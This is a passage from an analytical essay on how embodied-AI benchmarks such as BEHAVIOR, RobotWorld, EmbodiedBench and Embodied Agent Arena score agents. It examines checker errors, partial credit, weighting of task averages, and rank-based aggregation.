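| Best past result for each task | 55.2% | 0.738 |
| Best past result for each starting arrangement | 79.5% | 0.891 |

Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules, teams must submit a single evaluation run of their final policy. Scores on hidden arrangements decide the final ranking of the teams that receive a hidden test. These scores can differ greatly from those on the public arrangements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a public Q-score of 0.641 for its A²-MEAS system, while the fourth-placed entry, which used a method of the same name, scored 0.498 on the hidden arrangements, though the two may have been different versions. IF1001's public and hidden scores were almost identical.

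### What a checker has to verify

Every success rate and Q-score depends on a program that checks whether a condition holds. In RobotWorld, Yang and colleagues had to write or adapt such checkers for 84 tasks, and their examples show how ambiguous ordinary instructions can be. An instruction to put three pieces of fruit on a plate could mean exactly three or at least three, so a robot that puts four on the plate passes only under the second reading.

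Reaching the correct final position is often not enough to pass. The gripper also has to let go of the mug, for example. Other tasks require stability over time. A drone carrying a load has to stay within all its limits at once for at least the final two seconds, and the count restarts if it breaks any of them. Without this rule, a drone could pass by swinging through the correct position on its way to a crash.

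In other tasks the order of events matters. When a piano piece repeats a note, the robot must release the key before pressing it again, so holding the key down does not count as playing the note twice. For reverse parking, the checker tests how the car entered the space and whether it crossed a boundary, so a perfect final position doesn't make up for driving in forwards.

BEHAVIOR's checker considers only the final state of the objects named in the goal. Rasouli and colleagues object that a robot can drop a chopping board or hit the furniture and still receive full credit. They propose adding conditions for objects that the robot uses along the way. In one of their examples, these conditions lower the score of a robot that drops the board only from 0.67 to 0.63, though a user might consider the mistake more serious than that.

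A checker can err by accepting a failure or rejecting a success. If *s* is the true success rate, *a* the share of failures that the checker accepts, and *r* the share of successes that it rejects, the reported success rate is *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*. When both error rates are 5%, an agent with a true success rate of 10% scores 14%, and one with a true success rate of 90% scores 86%. Occasional random errors therefore tend to raise low scores. A systematic error can lower them. For example, if the checker requires a condition that no agent can satisfy, every agent scores zero.

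When every agent fails a task, it can be hard to tell whether the task is hard or the test has a systematic error. Huang and colleagues included eight tasks in which a simulated person has to sit down, and none of their ten agents succeeded at any of them. In seven of the eight, Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimeters of the target and gave the command to sit. In one case, both it and DeepSeek's model reported being seated and stopped, but the checker marked both attempts as failed without showing which condition of posture or contact was missing. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged when to stop. That may well be right, but the results would look the same if the checker were too strict or if the available commands could not produce an acceptable sitting posture.

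A successful run using the same commands as the agent would prove that a task can be solved. A developer can also place the objects in the correct final state by hand and confirm that the checker accepts it, but Yang and colleagues explain that this does not prove an agent could reach that state. They tested their scoring logic with correct, incorrect and borderline cases, but they have successful runs for only some tasks, so some of RobotWorld's unsolved tasks could be unsolvable.

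Scoring software also has bugs. In October 2025, five weeks after launch, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) organizers fixed an error in how they assigned partial credit. In September 2026, less than three weeks before the next deadline, they corrected the state of light switches and improved the metrics for when several simulations run together. Scores from before and after such a fix may not be comparable, even for the same robot and tasks.

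### Partial credit or full success?

The BEHAVIOR organizers rank teams by Q-score because they consider it "a smoother, more reliable way to compare policies" than a success rate. The 2025 results support this choice. Nearly nine in ten attempts failed, and a success rate would not show that the top two teams got much further in their failed attempts than the others did. Partial credit also helps developers see whether a change has brought a robot closer to finishing a task it still fails.

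Partial credit doesn't help with every hard task. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) examines six tasks from the 2025 challenge on which earlier entries had struggled. Comet's Q-score was zero on all six, so partial credit could not distinguish a policy that nearly satisfied its first condition from one that never moved.

A more serious objection is that the conditions are not equal units of progress. A condition, however difficult it is, is worth 50 points in a task with two conditions and 10 points in a task with ten. Yang and colleagues count only complete successes in RobotWorld and do not average partial scores across tasks.

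An agent can get a low partial score even when it was close to finishing. Huang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to wash a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. DeepSeek's model washed the soap and put it in an object called `Bathtub`, which satisfied one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same at first, then moved the soap to `BathtubBasin`, the inside of the tub, which satisfied all three and raised the score from 33 to 100. Conversely, in a task with one very hard step, a robot can earn most of the points without being close to success.

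The best argument for counting only full successes is that people want their chores finished. A robot that takes food out of the refrigerator and never puts it back satisfies some of the task's conditions but leaves the food to spoil. Rasouli and colleagues saw the 2025 winner's robot put a chicken on a shoe rack and a shoe in the refrigerator. The Q-score neither adds nor subtracts points for such mistakes.

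Full success is also partly arbitrary, because it depends heavily on which conditions the designers included. If they had not required the robot to close the cabinet in the first example, the same attempt would have scored 100 under either rule, instead of 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 75 with partial credit.

The success rate, preferably with a penalty for damage, is more useful for deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a chore, while partial credit is better for comparing systems that rarely finish anything. Publishing both takes almost no extra work, since the same checker produces them, and together they can show more than either does alone. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's tidying score of 22.77 in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues could mean that it tidied nearly a quarter of the rooms completely and did nothing in the rest, or that it put away nearly a quarter of the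 items in every room without finishing any room. A success rate would distinguish these two cases.

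## What does an average across task families weigh?

Most benchmark designers combine the scores for task families into one number by taking an average with equal weights. But they can give equal weight to families, domains, source benchmarks or single episodes, and an agent's average can differ with each choice even when its successes and failures are the same.

### Four kinds of equal weight

Suppose an agent puts dishes in the sink in 27 of 30 episodes, puts laundry in the basket in 6 of 10, and counts objects correctly in 0 of 10. Its scores for the three task families are 90%, 60% and 0%. Dishes and laundry belong to a tidying domain, and counting is its own domain. The benchmark's designers took the dish and counting items from one older benchmark and the laundry items from another.

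| Average | Formula | Meaning of the terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-equal | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ) / *k* | *x* is the score of one family | 50 |
| Domain-equal | (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m* | *d* is the mean of the family scores in one domain | 37.5 |
| Source-equal | (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ) / *n* | *b* is the mean over all episodes from one source | 63.8 |
| Episode-equal | (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₜ) / *t* | *e* is the score of one episode | 66 |

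In the episode-equal average, a family's weight is its share of the episodes. Dishes get 60% of the weight only because the benchmark has many dish items. In the domain-equal average, counting gets half the weight because no other family shares its domain. None of the four results is a mistake, but a reader who sees only an average of 66 would form a very different opinion of this agent from one who sees only an average of 37.5.

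The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 gave each of its 50 tasks the same number of attempts, so its task-equal and episode-equal success rates are identical. Zhang and colleagues report the task-equal average for their eight household tasks. They do not report how many items each task has, so readers cannot calculate the episode-equal average from the paper.

### Points of different sizes

The plain mean also gives a point the same weight in every task, although points measure different things. In the eight-task benchmark, they stand for correct answers in counting, items put away in tidying and a judgment of neatness in table setting. These quantities have no common unit, so combining them requires choosing how much each one counts.

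Second place in the published ranking depended on how generously table setting was scored relative to the other tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash on counting, and Flash scored 11.5 points more than o3 on table setting. Flash finished ahead by less than 0.2 points on the overall average. If the judges of the tables had been stricter and had given every model half as many points, the order of the models on that task would be the same, but o3 would move into second place overall, with 22.0 to Flash's 21.4.

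In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) explain that if one task has a much wider range of scores than the others, a multi-task benchmark's average may mostly reflect that task. They add that even when the ranges are similar, points may be easier to gain in one task than in another, so developers are rewarded more for improving at the easier one.

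Converting everything to a scale from 0 to 100 does not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues had to do this for a test in which models estimate how a camera has moved. The errors come in degrees (for rotation, *r*) and in centimeters (for distance, *t*). To show them in a chart beside other abilities, they calculate an index:

*G* = 50 × [exp(−*r*/45) + exp(−*t*/150)]

A model with no error scores 100, and the index falls toward 0 as the errors grow. The numbers 45 and 150 determine how fast it falls, and they don't follow from any fact about cameras. With the published errors, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max scores 51.6. Replacing 150 with 300 raises Fable to 63.1 and Qwen to 63.3, which reverses their order. Huang and colleagues use the index only to compare profiles, and they warn that it is not a probability of success.

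### Reweighting the eight household tasks

Each of the eight tasks has a nominal weight of 12.5% in the published average, but its actual influence can be much larger or smaller. The shares and reweighted averages below are simple calculations from the scores published by Zhang and colleagues, and do not appear in their paper.

One way to measure a task's influence on the average is by its share of a model's total points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 196.27 points across the eight tasks, an average of 24.53. Counting and gift selection account for 116.06 of those points, or 59%.

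Another way to weigh a task is by how much it contributes to the differences between models. A task on which all models get the same score adds points to every average but doesn't affect the ranking. Each task's share of the differences is the covariance between its scores and the models' total scores (how much the two rise and fall together), divided by the variance of the totals. The eight shares add up to 100%.

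| Task | Share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's points | Share of variance, all 17 models | Share of variance, without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 24.5% | 26.1% | 16.4% |
| Selecting gifts | 34.7% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Building blocks | 5.1% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 2.6% | −0.1% | −1.3% |
| Understanding buttons | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Setting tables | 13.6% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
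| Tidying up rooms | 11.6% | 15.2% | 26.4% |
| Preparing baggage | 6.3% | 7.2% | 10.3% |

Counting and gifts also account for 59% of the variance. The two percentages match by coincidence, but both support the same criticism. The benchmark is supposed to test agents that act in a home, yet more than half of its average comes from two tasks in which the agent only answers in text.

But the variance shares depend on which models are in the sample. Qwen-VL-plus and Llama 3.2 each scored 6 in counting, while every other model scored at least 28. Without these two, the combined share of counting and gift selection drops from 59% to 42%, and tidying has as much influence as gift selection. So the weak models' averages differ from the rest mainly because of the text tasks, while tidying matters much more among the stronger models.

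The jigsaw has a slightly negative share, which means that models with higher totals did slightly worse on it. If Zhang and colleagues had left it out, the ranking would have changed only in that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose published averages differ by 0.01, would have swapped places. But the jigsaw lowers the average of every model except Llama 3.2. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the remaining seven tasks is 27.3.

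Weighting the three domains equally would make the imbalance worse. Object understanding has only two tasks, counting and gifts, while spatial intelligence and social activity have three each. Counting and gifts would therefore have a weight of 16.7% each, and the other six tasks 11.1% each. The two text tasks would then supply 68% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which would rise to 28.3. o3 would come second with 27.0, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 26.6, the reverse of their published order. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 would fall from seventh place to ninth.

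Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is much more secure than Flash's second. o3 would overtake Pro only if counting weighed more than three times as much as each of the other tasks, but it would overtake Flash if counting weighed just 12% more.

The average score is less robust to the choice of tasks and weights than the identity of the top-ranked model. Depending on the weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average could fall anywhere between its worst task score, 3.33, and its best, 68.06. Only unreasonable weights would produce those extremes, but modest changes to the list of tasks also make a large difference. Without the counting and gift-selection tasks, its average is 13.4. If a second question-and-answer task as easy as gift selection replaced the jigsaw task, its average would be 32.4. Both averages are low, but the second is more than twice the first.

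### Thirteen robot benchmarks, two winners

Huang and colleagues published results in which the winning model depends on the kind of average used. They tested ten models on 182 robot manipulation tasks from 13 existing benchmarks, with one episode per task. The first two rows of the table show their results for two of the models, and the third is calculated from their counts.

| Average | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
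|---|---|---|
| Episode-equal, 182 tasks | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Source-equal, 13 sources | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| Episode-equal, without RoboTwin, 132 tasks | 48.5% | 50.0% |

The reversal comes mostly from RoboTwin, a benchmark for robots with two arms. Opus completed 23 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks and Gemini completed 14. On the other 132 tasks, Gemini completed two more than Opus, partly because it did better on CALVIN and RLBench. RoboTwin supplies 27% of the episodes but is one of 13 sources, so its weight drops to less than 8% when all sources count equally.

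One argument for treating the source-equal average as the corrected one is that a benchmark's size often depends more on its designers' time than on its importance. Another is that tasks from the same source share a simulator and a set of commands, so a model that handles RoboTwin's commands well can gain on dozens of tasks at once.

But weighting the sources equally causes a different distortion. Robosuite, another of the 13, supplies only five tasks, two of which are the same lifting task from different random starts, while RoboTwin supplies 50 distinct tasks. In the source-equal average, one success in robosuite therefore adds 1.5 percentage points, about ten times as much as one in RoboTwin. Gemini completed all five robosuite tasks. If it had failed two of them, Opus would have led the source-equal average too.

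Neither average is a good reason to call one of these models the better robot controller. Opus is much better at RoboTwin, and the two are close on the rest combined. In task planning, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra leads under both rules, beating Gemini 4 Argon by 80.3% to 70.1% over 157 planning episodes and by 75.2% to 65.3% over the six sources.

The average score there still depends on the mix of tasks. ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, supplies 73 of the 157 planning tasks, and VirtualHome's symbolic programs supply another 21. When Huang and colleagues removed both, Astra still led, but its success rate fell to 66.7%, and Qwen 3.8 Max's fell from 36.9% to 15.9%. The 36.9% figure would mislead someone who wanted to know how well Qwen plans household tasks from images.

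### A published average with unclear weights

Readers can reconstruct the averages above from the published information. It is less clear how the average was calculated for the seating test in the TongSIM platform paper by Sun and colleagues. The results table has separate columns for embodied preferences (such as sitting far from the kitchen), social preferences (such as sitting with classmates) and conflicts between guests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 40.6, 56.2 and 85.7 in these columns. The equally weighted mean is 60.8, but the published average is 47.8, and the paper does not state the weights.

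The separate paper on the test, *S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial explanation. Each guest typically has one to five preferences but at most two conflicts, and each preference or conflict has one of three strengths. If the scorer pools them all, conflicts will count for less than a third of the score because there are fewer of them.

That cannot be the full explanation if the weights are the same for every model. Doubao 1.5 and GPT-4o have identical scores for both kinds of preference. Doubao scores 10.8 points higher on conflicts, but its average is only 0.1 points higher, so conflicts would need almost no weight. Social preferences would then need a weight of about 20% to produce Doubao's average and about 49% to produce GPT-5's. No fixed set of weights for the three columns fits both. Perhaps the average uses the strengths of the preferences in a way the columns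 don't show.

A reader would describe the same model quite differently depending on which of the three columns they saw. The model sounds socially capable if they see that it avoids 86% of the conflicts between guests, but not if they see only its average of 47.8.

Sun and colleagues are more explicit about another test in the same paper, in which a robot crosses a crowded intersection. They give the formula for the total score, which weights efficiency at 0.2, success at 0.2, safety at 0.3 and keeping a polite distance from pedestrians at 0.3. Readers who disagree with these weights can replace them. With four equal weights, the better of the two planning programs would score about 47 instead of 43.

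### Alternatives to the mean

There are several alternatives to the mean. The next table compares six models from the eight-task benchmark using four averages and an average rank. All figures except those in the first column are again calculated from the published scores. A lower average rank is better.

| Model | Task-equal mean | Domain-equal mean | Median | Geometric mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
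| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5 | 28.3 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.1 | 26.6 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5 | 24.1 | 12.5 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 6.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is first in every column. Nearly everything below it moves.

The median is the middle score, or with eight tasks the mean of the fourth and fifth. It limits the influence of a few unusually easy or hard tasks, which is useful when two tasks supply most of the points. But it ignores how far the other six scores are above or below the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro could improve from 48 to 100 in counting and from 68 to 100 in gift selection, and its median would still be 17.6. Ranked by median, o3 falls to fifth place because its best result, in counting, no longer raises its overall score.

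The geometric mean of eight scores is the eighth root of their product. Doubling any score has the same effect on it, whether the score rises from 3 to 6 or from 30 to 60, so a model cannot easily make up for a very bad task with a very good one. That suits a household robot, which has to be at least passable at everything. But a single zero makes the mean zero, and ten of the 17 models have at least one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 0 because of the button task, where even the best model scored only 5. GPT-4o-mini gets 7.8, although Claude did better on five of the eight tasks. Adding a small number to each score first avoids the zeros, but then the ranking may depend on the number chosen.

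Another option is to rescale each task before averaging, so that random choices score 0 and a human under the same conditions scores 100. If *c* is the chance score and *h* the human score, a model's score *x* becomes 100 × (*x* − *c*) / (*h* − *c*). A point on any task then represents one percent of the distance from chance to human performance, so this option does more than the others to supply the missing common unit. It would also remove any points that the models gained by chance in the jigsaw.

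Rescaling needs two reference scores per task, one for chance and one for humans, and Zhang and colleagues have neither. The choice of reference can also matter as much as the choice of weights. The 17 jigsaw scores span 3.5 points. Suppose chance is 5. If humans score 100, rescaling widens the span to 3.7 points. If humans struggle with the same commands and camera views and score 30, it widens the span to 14 points, and a task that had almost no effect on the ranking now has a substantial one. Rescaling greatly magnifies small differences between models when humans barely beat chance.

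### Ranks and votes

Average rank avoids the problem of units. We rank the models on each task, then average each model's ranks across tasks. Because this uses only the order of the models, one task can measure accuracy and another neatness.

Average rank, however, ignores the size of the differences between scores. In the jigsaw, Grok 3 is first and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 15th, although less than three points separate them. In counting, o3, with 54, is also 14 places above Llama 4 Scout, with 28. A jigsaw result that may be mostly luck therefore lowers Gemini's average rank as much as scoring 28 instead of 54 in counting would. Doubao is seventh by the mean but fourth by average rank, partly because it leads the block and button tasks, where no model did well.

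Another defect of average ranks is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Among all 17 models, GPT-4o has a slightly better average rank than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.69 to 7.75. If we remove o4-mini, Claude is ahead, 7.25 to 7.38, although neither model's scores have changed. Claude moves up more places because o4-mini beats it on four tasks, but beats GPT-4o on only two and ties with it on one.

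Zhang and Hardt connect this defect to a result about elections by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. Applied to benchmarks, the conditions require that (1) no single task dictates the result, (2) model A ranks above model B overall if every task puts A above B, (3) the overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, and (4) the rule works for every possible combination of rankings. Average rank violates the third condition, as the o4-mini example shows.

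Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt argue that averages have a matching weakness. They changed tasks without changing the order of the models on each task, for example by adding random labels, which compresses the differences between scores. These changes reordered the models on a well-known leaderboard that uses average scores. Halving the table-setting scores, which would put o3 ahead of Flash, is the same kind of change.

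A study of seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine ranks found that the more model rankings differ between tasks, the more easily an irrelevant change alters the overall ranking. The study measures this difference on a scale from 0, where the rankings are identical, to 1, where they are as inconsistent as random rankings. By its formula, the eight household tasks score 0.59. This is some evidence that the tasks test different things, as the designers wanted, but it also means that the combined ranking depends heavily on how the results are combined.

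Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, had already proposed replacing the mean with voting rules and argued that averaging may have created an "illusion of progress". Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply to the pessimistic reading of Arrow. They prefer to compare models in pairs, with A beating B if more voters favor A than B. Their voters are different measures of one task, such as accuracy and speed, though they note that tasks can also be voters.

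Pairwise voting can produce a cycle with no winner. In an exam on formal logic, GPT-4 beat a Qwen model on accuracy and length of output, Qwen beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects when they searched over sets of three measures. They also found that average ranks were unreliable, since adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

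They mainly argue that Arrow's fourth condition is too strong, because a benchmark only has to handle the combinations of rankings that occur, not every conceivable one. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it, pairwise voting always produces a consistent ranking. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they checked. Circular rankings are therefore common but avoidable, and one can test for them before publishing a ranking.

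If each task in the eight-task benchmark counts as one vote between two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats each of the other 16 models. Its narrowest wins are over Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both by four tasks to three with one tie. On each of the three tasks where Flash scores higher, it leads by less than half a point.

### When a simple mean is good enough

A simple mean works well when every task is scored in the same unit and the weights match a real question. If all scores are success rates, the task-equal mean is the probability that the agent succeeds on a random item from a randomly chosen task family. The episode-equal mean is the probability that it succeeds on an item picked at random from the whole benchmark. Someone choosing a robot could instead weight each chore by how often it comes up at home, so that tidying a kitchen counts for more than solving a jigsaw.

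The choice of weights also matters little when models rank in the same order on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all eight tasks, so it has the higher average under any set of positive weights. For models that each win some tasks, a simple check is to calculate the average in two or three defensible ways. If the order stays the same, as it does for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in planning, the mean is an acceptable summary. If the order changes, as it does for o3 and Flash, the benchmark does not show which model is better.

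By these standards, the mean published by Zhang and colleagues adequately supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 17 models on these tasks. It is a poor basis for judging how much of a household's work the model can do. An average of 24.53 does not mean that Gemini can do a quarter of the chores, or that it completes a quarter of each one.

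## What do results by task and domain add, and how firm are they?

All 17 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better on some of the eight household tasks than on others, which an average such as 24.53 doesn't show. Scores vary far more between tasks than between models, so the results are easier to understand task by task.

### The eight columns

The medians in this table are simple calculations from the published scores.

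| Task | Output | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Text | 6.80 | 56.70 | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | Text | 6.00 | 38.00 | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | Actions | 4.67 | 16.67 | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying up rooms | Actions | 0.42 | 6.30 | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Preparing baggage | Actions | 0.00 | 4.23 | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
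| Building blocks | Actions | 0.00 | 6.25 | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Actions | 4.50 | 6.40 | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | Text, after trying the buttons | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 |

The button task has a floor effect, meaning nearly all systems score near the minimum and their scores do not show how they differ. A model that pressed every button but misread what happened would get zero, as would one that never found the buttons. If a developer fixed the second model's search, its score would not change until it also learned to interpret what it saw.

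The scores seem to rest on few answers. Button scores rise in steps of 1.67, or one in 60, which would fit about 60 items. Counting scores are all even whole numbers, which would fit about 50. With 60 button items, Doubao's winning score of 5.00 would mean three correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.33 would mean two. All 17 models together would have given 16 correct answers in 1,020 attempts.

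Gift scores vary in much finer steps, of 0.02. This would fit 50 items graded in whole points from 0 to 100, rather than marked right or wrong. The scorer may have given partial credit for a reasonable second choice, although the paper describes the measure as accuracy. If so, part of the large gap between gifts and counting comes from how answers were marked.

Chance may explain nearly all of the jigsaw scores. When a jigsaw's pieces are in random order, an average of one piece is in the correct place, however many pieces there are. A random arrangement of a 16-piece puzzle would therefore score 6.25 points on average, and the 17 models average 6.31. Their scores also vary about as much as they would by luck alone over 40 puzzles, a number that fits the increments between scores in this column. A model could therefore do equally well without moving any pieces. This is only a suspicion, because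 the paper does not give the number of pieces, and most of the jigsaw scores in its September version were more than twice as high.

Tidying scores are much more informative, because they fall into two groups, with only two scores between 2 and 13. Doubao 1.5 and Grok 3 have nearly the same overall average, 19.2 and 18.6, but Grok put away 17% of the items correctly and Doubao 4%. Anyone choosing between them for a job that involves tidying would learn more from their tidying scores than from their averages.

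### Text answers and actions

The paper finds that models are strongest in object understanding, but their scores also differ by what the agent has to produce. All 17 models do better on the three tasks that end in a text answer than on the five that end in actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 39.8 on the text-answer tasks and 15.4 on the action tasks, o3 averages 41.1 and 12.0, and GPT-5 averages 36.1 and 12.8.

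This split also shows differences between models with similar overall averages. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o average 16.7 and 16.5 overall, but o4-mini has the higher average on text answers (35.9 against 27.2), while GPT-4o's average on actions is nearly twice as high (10.0 against 5.2).

The models may be good with objects, or they may just be better at answering than at acting. The next table arranges Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by both domain and output to help distinguish these possibilities.

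| Domain | Text-answer tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Object understanding | 58.0 (counting, gifts) | No tasks |
| Spatial intelligence | 3.3 (buttons) | 7.5 (blocks, jigsaw) |
| Social activity | No tasks | 20.6 (tables, tidying, baggage) |

Two of the six combinations of domain and output type have no tasks. Every object-understanding task ends in a text answer and every social task ends in actions, so comparing these two domains also means comparing two kinds of output. Reweighting the eight scores cannot separate the effect of domain from the effect of output type.

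Spatial intelligence is the only domain with both text-answer tasks and action tasks, and the text answers scored lower there. This is only weak evidence against the idea that text answers are easy, because the agent has to operate the buttons before it can answer, and because a jigsaw gives partial credit while a button answer does not. A better test would add the missing combinations of domain and task type. For example, the agent could fetch all the red cups in a room, which requires understanding objects but ends in actions, or look at a table and write down what is missing for three guests.

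### EmbodiedBench and the 28.9% figure

EmbodiedBench, from early 2025, was designed to break down results by task and domain. The models it tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o's score varies widely across the four environments.

| Environment | Items | What the agent outputs | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household) | 300 | Named actions, such as "find an apple" | 56.3% | 64.0% |
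| EB-Habitat (household) | 300 | Named actions, such as "pick" or "place" | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | Small moves and turns | 57.7% | 44.7% |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Seven numbers that position a robot arm | 28.9% | 25.4% |

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues write that models struggle with manipulation, "with the best model, GPT-4o, scoring only 28.9% on average". According to their results tables, this average covers only manipulation, the one environment in which the model had to steer a robot arm by writing coordinates. The percentages for the individual subsets work out to 66 successes in 228 items. GPT-4o's average over the four environments is 50.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is the same to one decimal place, so GPT-4o is not clearly the best model overall. The 28.9% figure does not represent the state of household agents in 2025, since GPT-4o succeeded more than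 half the time on household tasks.

The benchmark also sorts its items into six subsets, each meant to test one capability:

- Base items are ordinary tasks of low to medium difficulty.
- Common-sense items describe an object indirectly, for instance a refrigerator as a receptacle that keeps food fresh.
- Complex instructions bury the request in a longer text.
- Spatial items identify an object by its position relative to others.
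- Visual items identify it by its color or shape.
- Long-horizon items need many steps, typically more than 15 in EB-ALFRED.

Each household environment has 50 items per subset. Navigation has no spatial subset and manipulation has no long-horizon one, so an average over all subsets covers different capabilities in different environments.

Yang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon planning is consistently the hardest type of task. Their results support this for some models, but not for the two best. In EB-Habitat, GPT-4o completed 64% of the long tasks and 36% of the spatial ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 58% and 38%. In navigation, GPT-4o completed 55% of both the base and the long tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 63% on base tasks to 13% on long ones.

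### A thousand cases in five domains

Current models do much better on some domains of Embodied Agent Arena than on others. This suite, from October 2026, includes the planning and manipulation tests that Huang and colleagues ran on ten models. Its 1,000 cases come from 32 existing sources and a new set of 168 geometry cases. In three of the five domains, the model only answers questions about images or video. It estimates distances and camera positions (geometry, 370 cases), judges how objects relate (spatial reasoning, 220), or marks the part of an object that a robot should touch (affordance, 70). In the other two, planning (157) and manipulation (183, of which 182 are scored as pass or fail), the model acts in an environment.

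The last column of the table below adds up the results from ALFRED and ALFWorld, the two planning sources in which the agent does chores in rooms it sees through a camera.

| Model | Spatial reasoning | Planning | Manipulation | Household chores within planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% | 29 of 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% | 13 of 40 |
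| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% | 12 of 40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% | 5 of 40 |

Astra succeeded about twice as often in planning as in manipulation, so an average of the two would describe neither. Opus did almost equally well in both. Qwen nearly matched Astra at answering questions about space but completed fewer than half as many planning tasks. As in the eight-task benchmark, the domains also differ in the output they require, since all the planning cases require actions and none of the spatial reasoning cases do. But Astra and Qwen were given the same cases, and comparing them suggests that how well a model answers questions about a scene is a poor guide to whether it can carry out a task there.

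Of the 157 planning tasks, eight were solved by all ten models and 15 by none. Seven of the eight come from VirtualHome, where the model works with symbols and has no images. Eight of the 15 unsolved tasks are the sitting tasks in which the checker may have been too strict. The other seven are four household chores, two science experiments and one search for a television. Leaving out the sitting tasks raises Astra's planning score from 80.3% to 84.6%.

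Astra solved 126 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon solved 11 that Astra did not, and the other eight models together added only five more. These counts are more useful than another average because they show how often the models fail the same tasks.

### RobotWorld

The same models scored much lower on RobotWorld, which a different group led by another Yang released the same month. In *Use Across Diverse Tasks and Embodiments*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models once on each of RobotWorld's 84 tasks between September 30 and October 6.

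| Domain | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Solved by any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Mobile manipulation | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Legged movement and balance | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 13 | 21 |

Kimi K3 completed two tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one each. No model completed the other 63.

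The 20 mobile manipulation tasks are the most relevant to homes because they come from BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa, another household simulator. Astra completed four of them (20%), close to its overall rate of 19%. Opus completed none, although its overall rate was 15%. Opus's successes elsewhere include catching a robot dog's balance after a push and keeping a ball in the air with a drone. These are impressive, but they are little evidence of whether it could do a household task such as putting away the dishes.

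The two models also rank differently on manipulation in the two October suites. Opus leads Astra by 47.8% to 41.8% in the arena of Huang and colleagues, but trails by seven tasks to nine in RobotWorld's manipulation domain and by none to four in mobile manipulation. Both results could be correct, since the tasks, commands and budgets all differ, or the differences could be due to chance.

### Difficulty within a category

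Varying the difficulty within each domain is one way to find out whether a low domain score reflects a weakness in that ability or just harder items. *SMH-Bench* (2026) is a partial example from a related field, in which language models control lights, heating and other smart-home devices through text commands. Its 1,100 tasks cover seven categories and three sizes of home, from small apartments averaging five or six devices to a large house with 135.

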